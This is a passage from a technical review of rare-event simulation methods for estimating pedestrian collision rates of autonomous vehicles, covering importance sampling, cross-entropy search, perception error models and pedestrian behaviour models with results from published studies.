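This advantage can disappear when there are many disturbances, because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios for all of them, including those that don't affect the outcome. A good sampling distribution therefore has to leave the distributions of those irrelevant disturbances unchanged. Suppose a run has 599 other disturbances that have no effect on the outcome, and the tester also draws those from distributions 10 per cent too wide. Each one makes the weights slightly more variable, and together they raise the number of runs needed from 450 to about 5.2 million, which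 is more than direct simulation needs.

### The cross-entropy method

Testers rarely know in advance where to centre the sampling distribution. The *cross-entropy method* finds a centre in rounds. In each round, the program runs a batch of simulations, keeps the most dangerous few per cent, and fits the sampling distribution to those, using the weights to correct for the distribution they came from. It then draws the next batch from the fitted distribution, which makes that batch more dangerous.

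In the example, the first batch comes from the ordinary model, centred on zero. If the program keeps the top tenth of the errors, these exceed 1.28 and average 1.75, so it moves the centre to 1.75. The top tenth of the next batch exceeds 3.04, and the fitted centre moves to 3.32. In the third round, more than a tenth of the errors exceed 4, so the program fits the centre to the actual collisions and settles at 4.23. The search takes three rounds of perhaps 1,000 runs each, whereas direct simulation would need millions of runs.

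The name comes from the quantity that the fit minimises, which measures how far the sampling distribution is from the failure distribution. If the two matched perfectly, every collision would have a weight of p, and a single run would be enough to estimate p. But constructing such a sampling distribution requires already knowing p.

### Missing one route to a collision

Importance sampling can also give a precise but wrong answer. Suppose the car hits the pedestrian when its sensors place them more than four standard deviations too far to the left or right. The failure probability is now 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. A tester who knows only about errors to the right centres the sampling distribution on +4, so a draw below −4 has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. After 450 runs, the estimate is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, half the true value, with an apparent error of 10 per cent. After 450,000 runs, the apparent error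 has fallen to 0.3 per cent, but the estimate is the same.

The method is still correct on average, because a collision on the left would have a weight of more than 26 billion, but in practice the simulations would never produce one. The missed route could even be the more probable of the two without changing the apparent error.

A tester who knows about both routes can draw half of the errors from a distribution centred on +4 and half from one centred on −4. This gives the correct answer to within about 10 per cent, again with about 450 runs. A search that rewards variety, like the one Corso and colleagues used at a crosswalk, can help to find the routes first. Some testers also draw some of the runs from the ordinary model. If one-tenth of the runs come from that model, no weight can exceed 10, but 45 ordinary runs would almost never reveal a route with a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

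The cross-entropy method can work poorly here if it fits a single bell curve. The curve can cover the collisions on one side and miss those on the other, or it can widen to cover both, in which case most samples fall on the harmless values in between.

### Studies of vehicle traffic

The first large studies of this kind simulated only vehicles. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, used 403,581 lane changes recorded in the United States. From these they modelled another vehicle's speed, the gap, and the time until the two would collide, all treated as random and measured at the moment the other vehicle cuts in. The simulated car had adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking. They estimated the rate of conflicts (close approaches to the other vehicle) from 364 simulations using the cross-entropy method,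 while direct simulation took 5,900 for the same precision.

Zhao and colleagues report a much larger reduction in miles, by a factor of 2,000 to 20,000. For conflicts, importance sampling accounts for a factor of only about 16. The remaining factor of about 170 comes from simulating some 70 metres of driving for each lane change, instead of the 7.64 miles that drivers covered on average between lane changes. Any simulation that starts just before the dangerous moment achieves this second saving. Zhao and colleagues name pedestrian avoidance as a possible extension.

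O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, tested complete driving systems on a simulated motorway with five other vehicles. Neural networks trained on recorded traffic drove those vehicles, and the random quantities included 404 of the network's weights, so that driving styles varied between runs. The event was a time to collision below a threshold. For a car that relied mainly on lidar, the results at a threshold of 0.14 seconds were:

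| Method | Runs for the estimate | Estimated probability | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct simulation | 1,300,000 | 12.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 25% |
| Direct simulation | 100,000 | 20.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 71% |
| Cross-entropy | 100,000 | 19.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 45% |

With equal numbers of runs, the cross-entropy method is more precise. But the table leaves out the 100 rounds of 5,000 runs that the program used to find its sampling distribution. Direct simulation with all 600,000 runs would have had a relative error of about a third, so the cross-entropy method gained nothing in this case.

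For a car that steered by camera, finding the sampling distribution took only 20,000 runs. But at all four thresholds, the cross-entropy estimates were between a third and just over a half lower than those from direct simulation. A missed route would lower the estimates, but chance might also explain why all four were low, since they came from the same runs.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, dealt with the problem of too many disturbances. In their simulation, the surrounding vehicles follow natural driving behaviour nearly all the time. A neural network decides when one of them should make a dangerous manoeuvre, and with what probability. During training, the program discards every time step with no realistic chance of a crash. In one motorway experiment, this removed more than 99 per cent of the steps, and the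 network could learn from the rest.

On 400 metres of two-lane motorway, direct simulation needed 190 million tests to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent. Simulation with the trained traffic needed 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer. The same traffic also worked on a second driving system without retraining, so testers can reuse it across systems. Feng and colleagues then drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks and reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other.

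Feng and colleagues also checked the estimate against 234 million direct simulations. At a crash rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per test, those runs contained only about 37 crashes, which gives a relative error of 16 per cent. The check could therefore reveal that the estimate had missed a way of crashing that accounts for half of the crashes, but not one that accounts for a tenth. A version that trained the network on its own choices of manoeuvre underestimated the crash rate, and they rejected it. Their simulated traffic contains no pedestrians.

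### State-dependent sampling at a crosswalk

A sampling distribution that is the same at every step pushes the pedestrian towards the car even when the push makes no difference. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer make the distribution depend on the state of the scene. At each step, a neural network takes the state and outputs the average and spread of the distribution from which the simulator draws the next disturbances.

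The program keeps a set of runs and repeatedly proposes replacements. If a new run has a higher weight than the old one, the program always accepts it. If the weight is lower, the program accepts the run with a probability equal to the new weight divided by the old. Over many rounds, the set comes to resemble the failure distribution, and the program trains the network to produce similar runs. Because nearly all early runs are safe, the weights include a smooth score for how close each run came to a collision, which guides the program as the miss distance does in adaptive stress testing.

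One test scene adapts the crosswalk of Koren and colleagues. It uses the same kind of planner but has five disturbances per step instead of six. Ten million direct simulations gave a failure probability of 5.9 × 10⁻⁵. Delecki and colleagues then ran each method ten times with 50,000 simulations, on this scene and on a pendulum that a controller is designed to keep upright against random pushes.

| Method | Crosswalk: average error | Crosswalk: average size of error | Pendulum: average error | Pendulum: average size of error |
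|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct simulation | +15% | 28% | −39% | 81% |
| Cross-entropy | −22% | 22% | −54% | 53% |
| Earlier reinforcement learning method | −26% | 41% | −41% | 47% |
| State-dependent sampling | −2% | 9% | −4% | 6% |

The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, but the cross-entropy method sampled only one side, so its estimates were about half the true value, as in the two-route example above. The estimates had a spread of only 5 per cent, so a tester who repeated the method to check it would have been wrongly reassured.

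At the crosswalk, state-dependent sampling steered the pedestrian into the road and then slowed them down, which kept them in front of the car for longer. Its estimates had a spread of 13 per cent. Direct simulation would need about a million runs to match that, 20 times as many as state-dependent sampling used. The average error of 2 per cent is too small to distinguish from zero, because the reference value comes from about 590 collisions and has an error of about 4 per cent. The crosswalk result is the most relevant to pedestrian collisions, although the car uses a simple planner rather than current driving software.

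### Newer estimators

*Subset simulation* splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose one run in ten comes within 3 metres of the pedestrian, one in ten of those comes within 2 metres, and so on through five levels, the last of which is a collision. The probability of a collision is then 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. With 1,000 runs at each level, the relative error is about 21 per cent if the runs are independent, and direct simulation would need about 2.2 million runs to match it. But the program creates the runs at each later level by making small changes to those that reached the previous one, so the runs resemble each other and the error is larger.

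*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review conducted with industry practitioners, reports that they already use similar techniques and named the large number of variables in a driving scenario as a key limitation. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subsets with a mixture of sampling distributions so it can cover separate groups of failures. It reports accurate estimates of probabilities from 10⁻² down to 10⁻⁵, but on general engineering problems rather than cars.

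Diffusion models can represent scattered failures better than a single bell curve can. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared a diffusion model with the cross-entropy method in a driving scenario where the collisions had no common pattern. The diffusion model scored 0.89 and the cross-entropy method 0.64 on how well their samples matched the true failures. To estimate a collision rate from such samples, a tester also needs each sample's density q(x), which an ordinary diffusion model does not supply directly.

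The usual formula for the relative error is an approximation that is accurate only with enough runs. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator whose margin of error holds after a finite number of runs, at a stated level of confidence. Some standard tools for such guarantees, including Hoeffding's inequality, require an upper limit on the weights. In the two-route example, with every draw centred on +4, the weights have no upper limit, so the inequality cannot bound the error from the missed route.

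### From encounters to miles

A crosswalk simulation gives the probability of a collision per encounter. The tester multiplies this probability by the number of such encounters per mile to get a collision rate per mile. If the crosswalk car met a pedestrian this way once every 20 miles (an invented figure), a failure probability of 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ would mean about one collision every 340,000 miles.

The number of dangerous encounters also depends on how the car drives. Part I of *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of a car that stays out of other drivers' blind spots and so has fewer vehicles cut in on it. A test that starts with the cut-in does not measure this benefit. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a traffic simulator for whole journeys, in which dangerous encounters arise from the traffic itself and importance sampling makes them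 more frequent.

The 2025 version of *Behavioral Safety Assessment* reports a test of Autoware.Universe in this simulator, which found 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 330 miles. That is about 1,000 times the rate used for an average human driver. The test manipulates the surrounding vehicles, while pedestrians and cyclists appear in a separate set of fixed scenarios, so the figure is not a pedestrian collision rate.

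### Sampling error and model error

The relative errors so far are all *sampling errors*, which come from using a limited number of runs. *Model error* comes from differences between the probability model and the real world, and more runs do not reduce it.

The car that fails when the sensor error exceeds 4 shows how large model error can be. Suppose the physical limit stays the same, but the true standard deviation is 10 per cent smaller or larger than the tester assumed:

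| True standard deviation | Limit in true standard deviations | Failure probability | Compared with the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% smaller | 4.44 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7 times lower |
| As assumed | 4.00 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | the same |
| 10% larger | 3.64 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 times higher |

The failure probability varies by a factor of 31 as the standard deviation of the sensor noise goes from 10 per cent below its assumed value to 10 per cent above it. Using 45,000 runs instead of 450 would cut the sampling error from 10 to 1 per cent but would not narrow the 31-fold range. Near the assumed value, an error of 1 per cent in the standard deviation changes the failure probability by about 17 per cent. To keep this effect below 10 per cent, the tester would have to know the standard deviation to within 0.6 per cent, which takes about 14,000 independent measurements of the sensor. An error of 10 per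 cent in the number of encounters per mile changes the collision rate by only 10 per cent.

Even a perfectly measured standard deviation can give the wrong failure probability if the errors do not follow a normal distribution. Suppose that a reflection produces a very large error once in 10,000 encounters. This adds 10⁻⁴ to the failure probability, three times as much as all the ordinary noise, yet 14,000 measurements would contain only one or two such errors. Wrongly assuming that errors are independent can distort the estimate even more. On the sensor route described earlier, the probability that three errors all exceed two standard deviations is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ if they are independent, but 0.023, about 1,900 times higher, if one cause shifts all three readings together.

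The estimated collision rate also depends on the pedestrian model. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) compared a new model with the default one in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, using the same environment and test procedure. Collisions occurred in 23.3 per cent of 2,000 runs with the default model and in 7.5 per cent of 10,000 runs with the new one. The sampling errors are only about 1 and 0.3 percentage points, so the choice of pedestrian model explains nearly all of the threefold difference. Both rates are higher than on real roads.

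O'Kelly and colleagues accept that a failure probability is meaningful only if testers can estimate how traffic normally behaves. They argue that importance sampling remains useful for finding dangerous scenarios when that estimate is poor. This is a fair defence of using the method to search for failures, but the failure rate it produces would still be unreliable. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies that report failure rates without statistical evidence that the results reflect real-world outcomes.

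With importance sampling, a tester can show how much a failure rate depends on the model without running new simulations. If the tester keeps the disturbances and the outcome of every run, changing the assumed standard deviation changes only p(x) in the weights. The same 450 runs can produce all three rows of the table above, provided the sampling distribution still covers the collisions that contribute most to each estimate. The tester can therefore publish the failure probability as a range over plausible standard deviations, alongside the sampling error.

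## Measured sensor errors and pedestrian behaviour

A failure probability depends on the distributions of sensor errors and pedestrian movements. In most of the simulations so far, the testers chose these distributions themselves. They usually draw every error and acceleration independently from a normal distribution with mean zero.

The collision rate can depend heavily on the width of that distribution. Moss (2021), in *Predictive Risk for Efficient Black-Box Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a car approaching a stopped vehicle on a three-lane motorway, with random errors in the measured positions. Adaptive stress testing produced a collision in about 14 per cent of runs when the errors had a standard deviation of 3 metres, and in about 0.4 per cent when it was 2 metres. If a collision required only one error beyond a fixed limit in one direction, the rate would have fallen only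 to about 5 per cent, so these collisions probably depend on several errors together. Neither value came from a real sensor; Moss chose them to make failures common in one setting and rare in the other.

### Independent and persistent errors

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10 per cent of *frames*, or successive sensor snapshots. If misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. But whatever hides a pedestrian in one frame, such as a parked car, is usually still there in the next. If the probability of a miss immediately after another miss is 0.9, the probability of ten in a row is 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.039.

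The simplest model of this kind is a *Markov chain* with two states, detected and missed, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. To keep the overall miss rate at 10 per cent, a detected pedestrian must disappear in about one frame in 90 and then stay missing for ten frames on average. The two models have the same miss rate but give very different probabilities for long gaps:

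| Misses in a row | Independent frames | Persistent misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.066 |
| 10 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.039 |
| 14 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.025 |

In the crosswalk example, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared can delay braking by up to 0.41 seconds and still avoid hitting a pedestrian who steps out 15 metres ahead. At ten frames per second, five missed detections in a row are enough to cause a collision, and such a run is about 6,600 times as likely in the persistent model.

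Trackers bridge short gaps in detection but not long ones. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker drops an object after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses, 14 in all, lead to a crash.

A car may also respond late after the object reappears. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated motorway driving in which the car stopped detecting the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and started braking 0.6 seconds late on average. Collisions occurred in 27.3 per cent of runs. At 11.17 metres per second, a car travels 6.7 metres in 0.6 seconds. These gaps imitate deliberate lidar attacks, so the collision rate does not measure how often such gaps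 occur naturally. A car can also lose an object's history while still detecting the object, as Uber's test car did before the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona.

Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, examined how assuming that detector misses are independent affects a tracker. Many trackers calculate the probability that each object they follow exists. In one recording from KITTI, a public driving dataset, a lidar detector lost a car for three frames, probably because of its distance and black paint. If the tracker initially assigns a probability of 99.9 per cent to the car's existence and treats misses as independent, each with a probability of 5 per cent, three misses reduce the probability that the car exists to 11 per cent. With a model of persistent misses, the figure is 87.5 per cent.

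False detections also persist. In another recording, the detector mistook the combination of a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles for a vehicle. Under simple assumptions about how often such errors occur, a tracker that treats detections as independent would calculate a 99.8 per cent probability that the vehicle was real after four weak detections in a row.

Motro and Ghosh tested their changes on ten KITTI scenes with 281 vehicles. With a strong lidar detector, the full tracker scored 86.6 on a standard measure that combines missed objects, false detections and objects confused with one another. It scored 86.4 without the model of persistent misses and 81.4 without the model of persistent false detections. Modelling persistent misses made little difference to the score, but the score is calculated from errors over thousands of labelled positions, so one long gap in detecting one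 pedestrian would hardly change it.

Persistence also makes a miss rate harder to measure. In the Markov chain above, 1,000 frames contain about as much information on the miss rate as 59 independent frames, so the standard error of the measured rate is about 4 percentage points instead of 1. Filming more pedestrians improves the estimate much more than filming the same few for longer.

### Perception error models

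A *perception error model* takes the true positions of everything around the car and returns what the car's software would perceive. The tester places it between the simulator and the planner, so there is no need to simulate laser beams or camera images. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, write it as

perceived world = true world + error.

They divide the errors into four types: missed or false detections, wrong classifications, errors in measured quantities such as position and size, and changes in any of these over time. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) instead divides them into random jumps, measurement noise and bounded bias. A bias is an offset that does not average out. Averaging 100 readings reduces independent noise of 0.3 metres to 0.03 metres but leaves a bias of 0.3 metres unchanged. Models that assume every error averages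 zero leave out bias.

Early models used parameters set by hand. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), an earlier paper from the same group as *PEM*, modelled missed vehicles with two-state Markov chains and errors in a pedestrian's position with independent normal noise. The group varied the noise level to see when the car's behaviour changed, so it did not need to know how noisy a real sensor is.

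For the 2023 model, Piazzoni and colleagues used nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. Each scene lasts 20 seconds and includes camera, lidar and radar data, with the true positions of objects marked twice a second. They fitted the model in four steps:

1. They played the recorded sensor data into the perception software of Baidu's Apollo and saved the objects that it reported.
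2. They paired each reported object with a true object no more than 10 metres away. True objects without a partner counted as missed.
3. They sorted the results by distance in steps of 10 metres, by direction in sectors of 30 degrees and by how much of the object was visible, in four levels.
4. For each combination, they estimated a Markov chain for detection and a normal distribution for errors in distance and angle.

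The Markov chain's probabilities are estimated by counting. If objects in one group were missed 200 times, and in 150 of those cases were still missed in the next frame, the estimated probability that a miss persists is 0.75. Each combination has seven numbers to estimate, two for the chain and five for the position errors. A grid that reaches 100 metres has 480 combinations, so the total is 3,360 numbers, and some combinations contain few or no objects. Piazzoni and colleagues therefore pull each estimate towards those of neighbouring cells, most strongly where data are scarce.

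The model expresses distance errors as a proportion of the distance and direction errors as an angle, so the resulting position errors grow with distance. An error of one degree shifts a pedestrian's estimated position sideways by 0.17 metres at 10 metres and by 0.61 metres at 35 metres. More visible objects were generally easier to detect in every part of the grid. Piazzoni and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of visibility, because an average over hidden and visible objects can mislead.

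They then simulated a pedestrian crossing in front of a car driven by Apollo, 500 times for each set of sensors, and treated any approach within one metre as seriously as a collision. The car came that close in 99.2 per cent of runs with errors fitted to the camera alone, and in none with errors fitted to lidar alone or to all sensors combined. Comparing detection rates would not have revealed the problem, because the camera version detected the pedestrian about as often as the others. Its position errors were so large that the car did not recognise the danger.

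The 500 safe runs with lidar are compatible with a failure probability of up to 0.6 per cent, so they do not show that serious failures are very rare. This upper limit is about 100 times the rate of 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ in the crosswalk scene of the previous section.

The fit also has weaknesses that matter for pedestrians. The model does not separate types of object, so it misses a simulated pedestrian as often as an average object at the same distance, angle and visibility. The 10-metre limit lets the program pair an undetected pedestrian with another object several metres away and record a position error instead of a miss. True positions are marked only twice a second, so the data cannot show gaps much shorter than half a second, although a gap of 0.41 seconds is already too long in the example above. The model also leaves out weather and false detections.

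Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) argue in *EMPERROR* that simple models of this kind miss some of the ways detectors fail. They trained a larger neural network to imitate the errors of modern detectors, and report that it does so more faithfully than earlier models. Its errors raised the collision rate of a planner trained on human driving by up to 85 per cent. That figure comes from a stress test meant to expose weaknesses, so it does not estimate how often the planner would crash on the road.

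Many perception errors have no effect on safety. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, score a missed object by how hard the car would have to brake to avoid it. At 11.17 metres per second, the car must brake at 1.8 metres per second squared to avoid a pedestrian 35 metres ahead, and at 5.2 to avoid one 12 metres ahead. They score a false detection by how much speed it makes the car lose. On two public datasets, between 65 and 93 per cent of errors fell below the paper's thresholds for critical errors. An overall miss rate is therefore a poor guide to collisions, and testers need miss rates for situations where a miss would matter. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to choose which errors to study, but not as a replacement for simulations in which the car responds.

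### The Stanford risk-assessment framework

*Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* (Moss, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a system built at Stanford University that learns the distribution of sensor errors and then uses it to search for collisions. The insurance company Allstate sponsored the work. Earlier adaptive stress testing required a known probability for every disturbance, which a detailed simulator with camera images and lidar data does not provide.

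The framework works in two phases. In the first, the program runs the simulator with its sensors and perception software, and records the true state and the error in the perceived state at each step. It fits a *mixture density network* to these records. This is a neural network that takes the state and returns several normal distributions with a weight for each. With two of them, the density of an error x in state s is

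q(x | s) = w₁(s) N₁(x | s) + w₂(s) N₂(x | s),

where the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to one. In the second phase, tree search looks for the most likely collision using these densities, without running the slow sensor simulation. The program can then add the new states to its records and repeat both phases.

A mixture can represent occasional large errors that a single normal distribution makes almost impossible. Suppose 95 per cent of position errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 metres and 5 per cent have one of 3 metres. The probability of an error of more than 3 metres is then 1.6 per cent. Under a single normal distribution with the same overall variance, it is about 0.004 per cent, nearly 400 times lower. Because the weights and widths depend on the state, the network can also predict larger errors for distant pedestrians.

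Moss and colleagues checked the fit by adding normal noise with known parameters to the simulated positions and speeds and comparing the learned distribution with the true one. They measured the difference with the symmetric KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In the first comparison, the learned distribution scored 0.16, while normal distributions with randomly chosen parameters averaged 21.91. Some of their estimates of the ordinary KL divergence are negative, which is impossible for the exact value, so the estimates contain noticeable sampling error.

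This was an easy test, because a mixture of two bell curves only had to reproduce a single one. It does not show that the network would match a real lidar. The learned density also depends only on the current state, so errors in successive steps are independent given the state. A distribution of position errors also cannot represent a pedestrian who goes undetected for a second.

The experiments covered six scenes based on common types of crash in US government data. For the crosswalk, Moss and colleagues set the standard deviation of the position errors to 2 metres, if that is what their listed number means, compared with 0.32 metres in the 2018 crosswalk experiment. With a car driven by the Intelligent Driver Model, collisions occurred in 18.9 per cent of runs under ordinary random simulation and 69.7 per cent under tree search. The first collision came after about six runs with either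 method, so tree search hardly helped to find one sooner. At a junction where another car crossed, collisions occurred in 0.5 per cent of runs under random simulation and 34.1 per cent under tree search.

Moss and colleagues made the search more efficient in two ways. They rewarded it for closing the distance to the pedestrian at each step, and they used a trained network to complete each run instead of random disturbances. They then compared the Intelligent Driver Model with another simple driver model from Princeton and with a planner that optimises its movements over the next second or two. At the crosswalk, the results were:

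| Driving system | Runs with a collision | Average closure rate | Highest closure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 99.9% | 0.97 | 1.34 |
| Princeton model | 100% | 1.04 | 1.40 |
| Optimising planner | 90.8% | 2.92 | 6.80 |

The closure rate, which is the reduction in distance during the last time step before the collision, measures severity. The optimising planner crashed less often but harder, probably because it had no limit on acceleration. Moss and colleagues deliberately left the planner untuned to show how frequency and severity can conflict.

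The share of runs with a collision is a poor guide to how often collisions would happen on real roads. For the same car and crosswalk, it rose from 69.7 to 99.9 per cent when the search for failures improved, and Moss and colleagues call it a biased probability of failure. They combine it with six other measures by plotting all seven as distances from a centre and calculating the area enclosed, which serves as the risk score. The optimising planner had the lowest risk of the three systems over all six scenes, at 39.0, and the Intelligent Driver Model the highest, at 74.3, when the measures of failure were given extra weight. With equal weights, the optimising planner had the highest risk, at 22.9. The area also depends on the order of the measures around the plot, because the calculation multiplies each measure by those next to it. An insurer could use the separate measures, but the single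 score depends too much on the weights and the order to be used for ranking the three systems.

### Lidar failures in simulated rain

In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) applied the search directly to lidar data. They added artificial rain to 123 clear-weather scenes from nuScenes, using a physics-based program that removes lidar points, shifts their distances and inserts reflections from raindrops. The system under test consisted of a neural network that detects objects, a tracker, and another network that predicts where vehicles will go.

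The first experiment removed points from only one vehicle, which was turning left. Each point had an independent probability of 0.1 of disappearing. In the most likely failure the search found, 15 points disappeared from the front of the vehicle in a single frame. The detector then estimated that the vehicle was facing almost the opposite way, and the vehicle's predicted path went in the wrong direction. A rival method, Iterative Salience Occlusion (ISO), targets the points that matter most to the detector and removed 112 points over several frames.

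Each removed point lowers the log probability by 2.2, so removing the 15 points lowers it by 33 and removing the 112 points lowers it by 246. One splash of water could hide all 15 points at once, just as one reflection can shift several readings, and that single event could lower the log probability by far less than 33.

In the main experiment, a failure occurred when the tracker lost a vehicle or misplaced it by more than 2 metres, or when the five most confident predictions all ended more than 15 metres from the true position. Delecki and colleagues compared their search with ISO and with random simulation, which had the same limit of 2,000 iterations per scene. Light rain fell at 5 to 15 millimetres per hour and heavy rain at 20 to 40.

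| Method | Scenes with a failure | Average observations before failure |
|---|---|---|
| ISO, no rain model | 69.1% | 5.8 |
| Random simulation, heavy rain | 25.1% | 12.2 |
| Adaptive stress testing, heavy rain | 51.2% | 7.5 |
| Random simulation, light rain | 22.1% | 13.9 |
| Adaptive stress testing, light rain | 31.7% | 8.6 |

All the failures in this table were tracking failures. When only prediction failures counted, adaptive stress testing found them in 29.3 per cent of scenes, random simulation in 21.9 per cent and ISO in none. In one prediction failure, a vehicle beside the car pulled away from a traffic light and drove straight on, but rain made it appear to turn into the car's lane. Such a mistake could cause needless hard braking.

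ISO found the most failures overall, but it removed 8.1 per cent of the points on the affected vehicles, in a pattern that real weather is unlikely to produce. Adaptive stress testing in heavy rain removed 0.04 per cent. At that rate, a vehicle would need about 2,500 lidar points to lose one, so either most failures came from shifted points and false reflections, or the published figure is a fraction, not a percentage.

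These failure rates are the share of scenes in which at least one of 2,000 attempts produced a failure, so they are much higher than the chance of failure on a single drive through rain. The experiment tested only vehicles, and a pedestrian may be easier to lose because it reflects fewer laser beams than a car at the same distance. The results also depend on the rain program being realistic. The search took 90 minutes per scene, or about eight days for all 123, so a manufacturer could feasibly repeat it with pedestrians and recordings of real rain.

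### Pedestrians who are hard to detect

Size and visibility have long been the main difficulties in detecting pedestrians with cameras. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) sorted 148 missed pedestrians by cause and found that many were small in the image or partly hidden. Low contrast did not appear to lower the detector's confidence. Detectors have improved since then, but lidar has similar problems. *TRIM* (2026) lists sparse lidar returns, bad weather and complex occlusion as conditions in which detectors still miss road users. It investigates whether a detector's internal activity over several frames can give warning of a miss, which could work only if misses are statistically dependent on what came before.

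Recent work on weather points the same way. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) gives examples from clear weather, fog, rain and night. In fog, the detector still found large vehicles. In rain, it found a nearby vehicle but missed pedestrians and buses around it. This work does not supply the probabilities that a simulation needs. Individual images show that the failure happens, but not how often, at what distance or for how many frames in a row.

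Night recordings are also hard to compare with daytime recordings because they usually differ in more than the light. For example, fewer people are out, and they may behave differently. *DarkDriving* (2026) addresses this by pairing 9,538 daytime images with night images of the same scenes on a closed test field. If a detector finds an object in the daytime image but misses it in the matching night image, darkness is the likely cause. Testers also need ordinary recordings, because a test field cannot show how often pedestrians appear in the dark on real roads.

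A car also has to judge whether a person is about to cross. Takken and You (2026), in *NightSteps*, collected night-time dashcam videos from six cities, because researchers had trained most existing prediction models in good daylight. In 88.2 per cent of cases, people who watched the clips correctly predicted whether a pedestrian would cross. Their *F1 score*, which combines the share of crossings they caught with the share of their crossing predictions that were right, was 80.2 per cent. If they missed crossings as often as they wrongly predicted them, they missed about one crossing in five. It would therefore be optimistic to assume that a car can reliably read a pedestrian's intention at night.

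Miss rates may also differ between groups of people. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) examines fairness in pedestrian detection by pose and occlusion, and builds on earlier research into bias by age and gender. A child fills fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance, which is one reason to expect miss rates to differ by age.

An average miss rate can hide such a difference almost completely. Suppose a detector misses adults in 10 per cent of frames and children in 20 per cent (invented figures), and one pedestrian in twenty is a child. The overall miss rate is then 10.5 per cent. If frames are independent, ten misses in a row are about 1,000 times as likely for a child as for an adult. If each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9 for both groups, ten in a row are only twice as likely for a child. To estimate the risk to children, a tester therefore has to measure both how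 often the detector misses them and how long the misses last.

### Models of pedestrian movement

The simplest pedestrian model, from the 2018 experiment, assumes a steady walk with small random accelerations. Under this model, a pedestrian is extremely unlikely to set off from the kerb at a normal pace or to stop in the road. With steps of a tenth of a second, the probability that someone walking at 1.4 metres per second has stopped after three seconds is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. Real people stop much more often than that, to look at a phone or because a car has startled them.

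The model is wrong to assume that accelerations are independent, as it is for missed detections. A person who decides to stop slows down over several consecutive steps, but the model treats the slowing at each step as a separate chance event. A better model first draws an intention, such as walking on, stopping or running, and then draws movements that fit it. If 2 per cent of pedestrians stop, this better model can give stopping that probability.

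Another method is to replay recorded pedestrians. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tests driving models in a simulator that generates camera images while other road users follow their recorded paths. The planner made the same decision to stop or go with the generated images as with the originals in 99.0 per cent of frames, and the recorded human driving completed all 90 test events in the simulator without failing. But replayed pedestrians cannot respond to the car. Starting each test 1.2 seconds before the event limits the error this causes, but also excludes anything the car could have done sooner. The planner's decisions also differed in 1 per cent of frames, which is a large share when the failures of interest occur once in 10,000 encounters.

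In a third kind of model, the pedestrian responds to the car. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* treats crossing as a series of decisions by someone who sees the traffic imperfectly. A program learns by trial and error when to start crossing and how to move, under limits on its perception, its physical movement and how often it can decide. The simulated pedestrians reproduce ten patterns documented in real people, including when they start to cross, how they adjust on the way and how they cross several lanes. They also behave realistically in traffic environments that were not used in training.

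This model produced about a third as many collisions as the standard pedestrians in CARLA. The lower rate alone is not evidence that the model is realistic, because overcautious pedestrians would also reduce collisions. The ten patterns are better evidence, but they describe what people generally do, so a model can match all ten and still be wrong about how often someone runs out without looking.

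Testers can also train a neural network on recorded traffic, as O'Kelly and colleagues did for the vehicles in their motorway simulation. The network takes the positions and speeds of everyone nearby and returns a probability distribution for a person's next movement. Training raises the density it assigns to the movements people made. The network is usually judged by its average log density over all recordings, which rare behaviour hardly affects. If one crossing in 10,000 is a sudden run into the road, and the network gives such runs a density 1,000 times too low, the average log density falls by only 0.0007 per crossing. Testers therefore have to check rare behaviour separately, by comparing how often it occurs in the simulation and in recordings not used to train the network.

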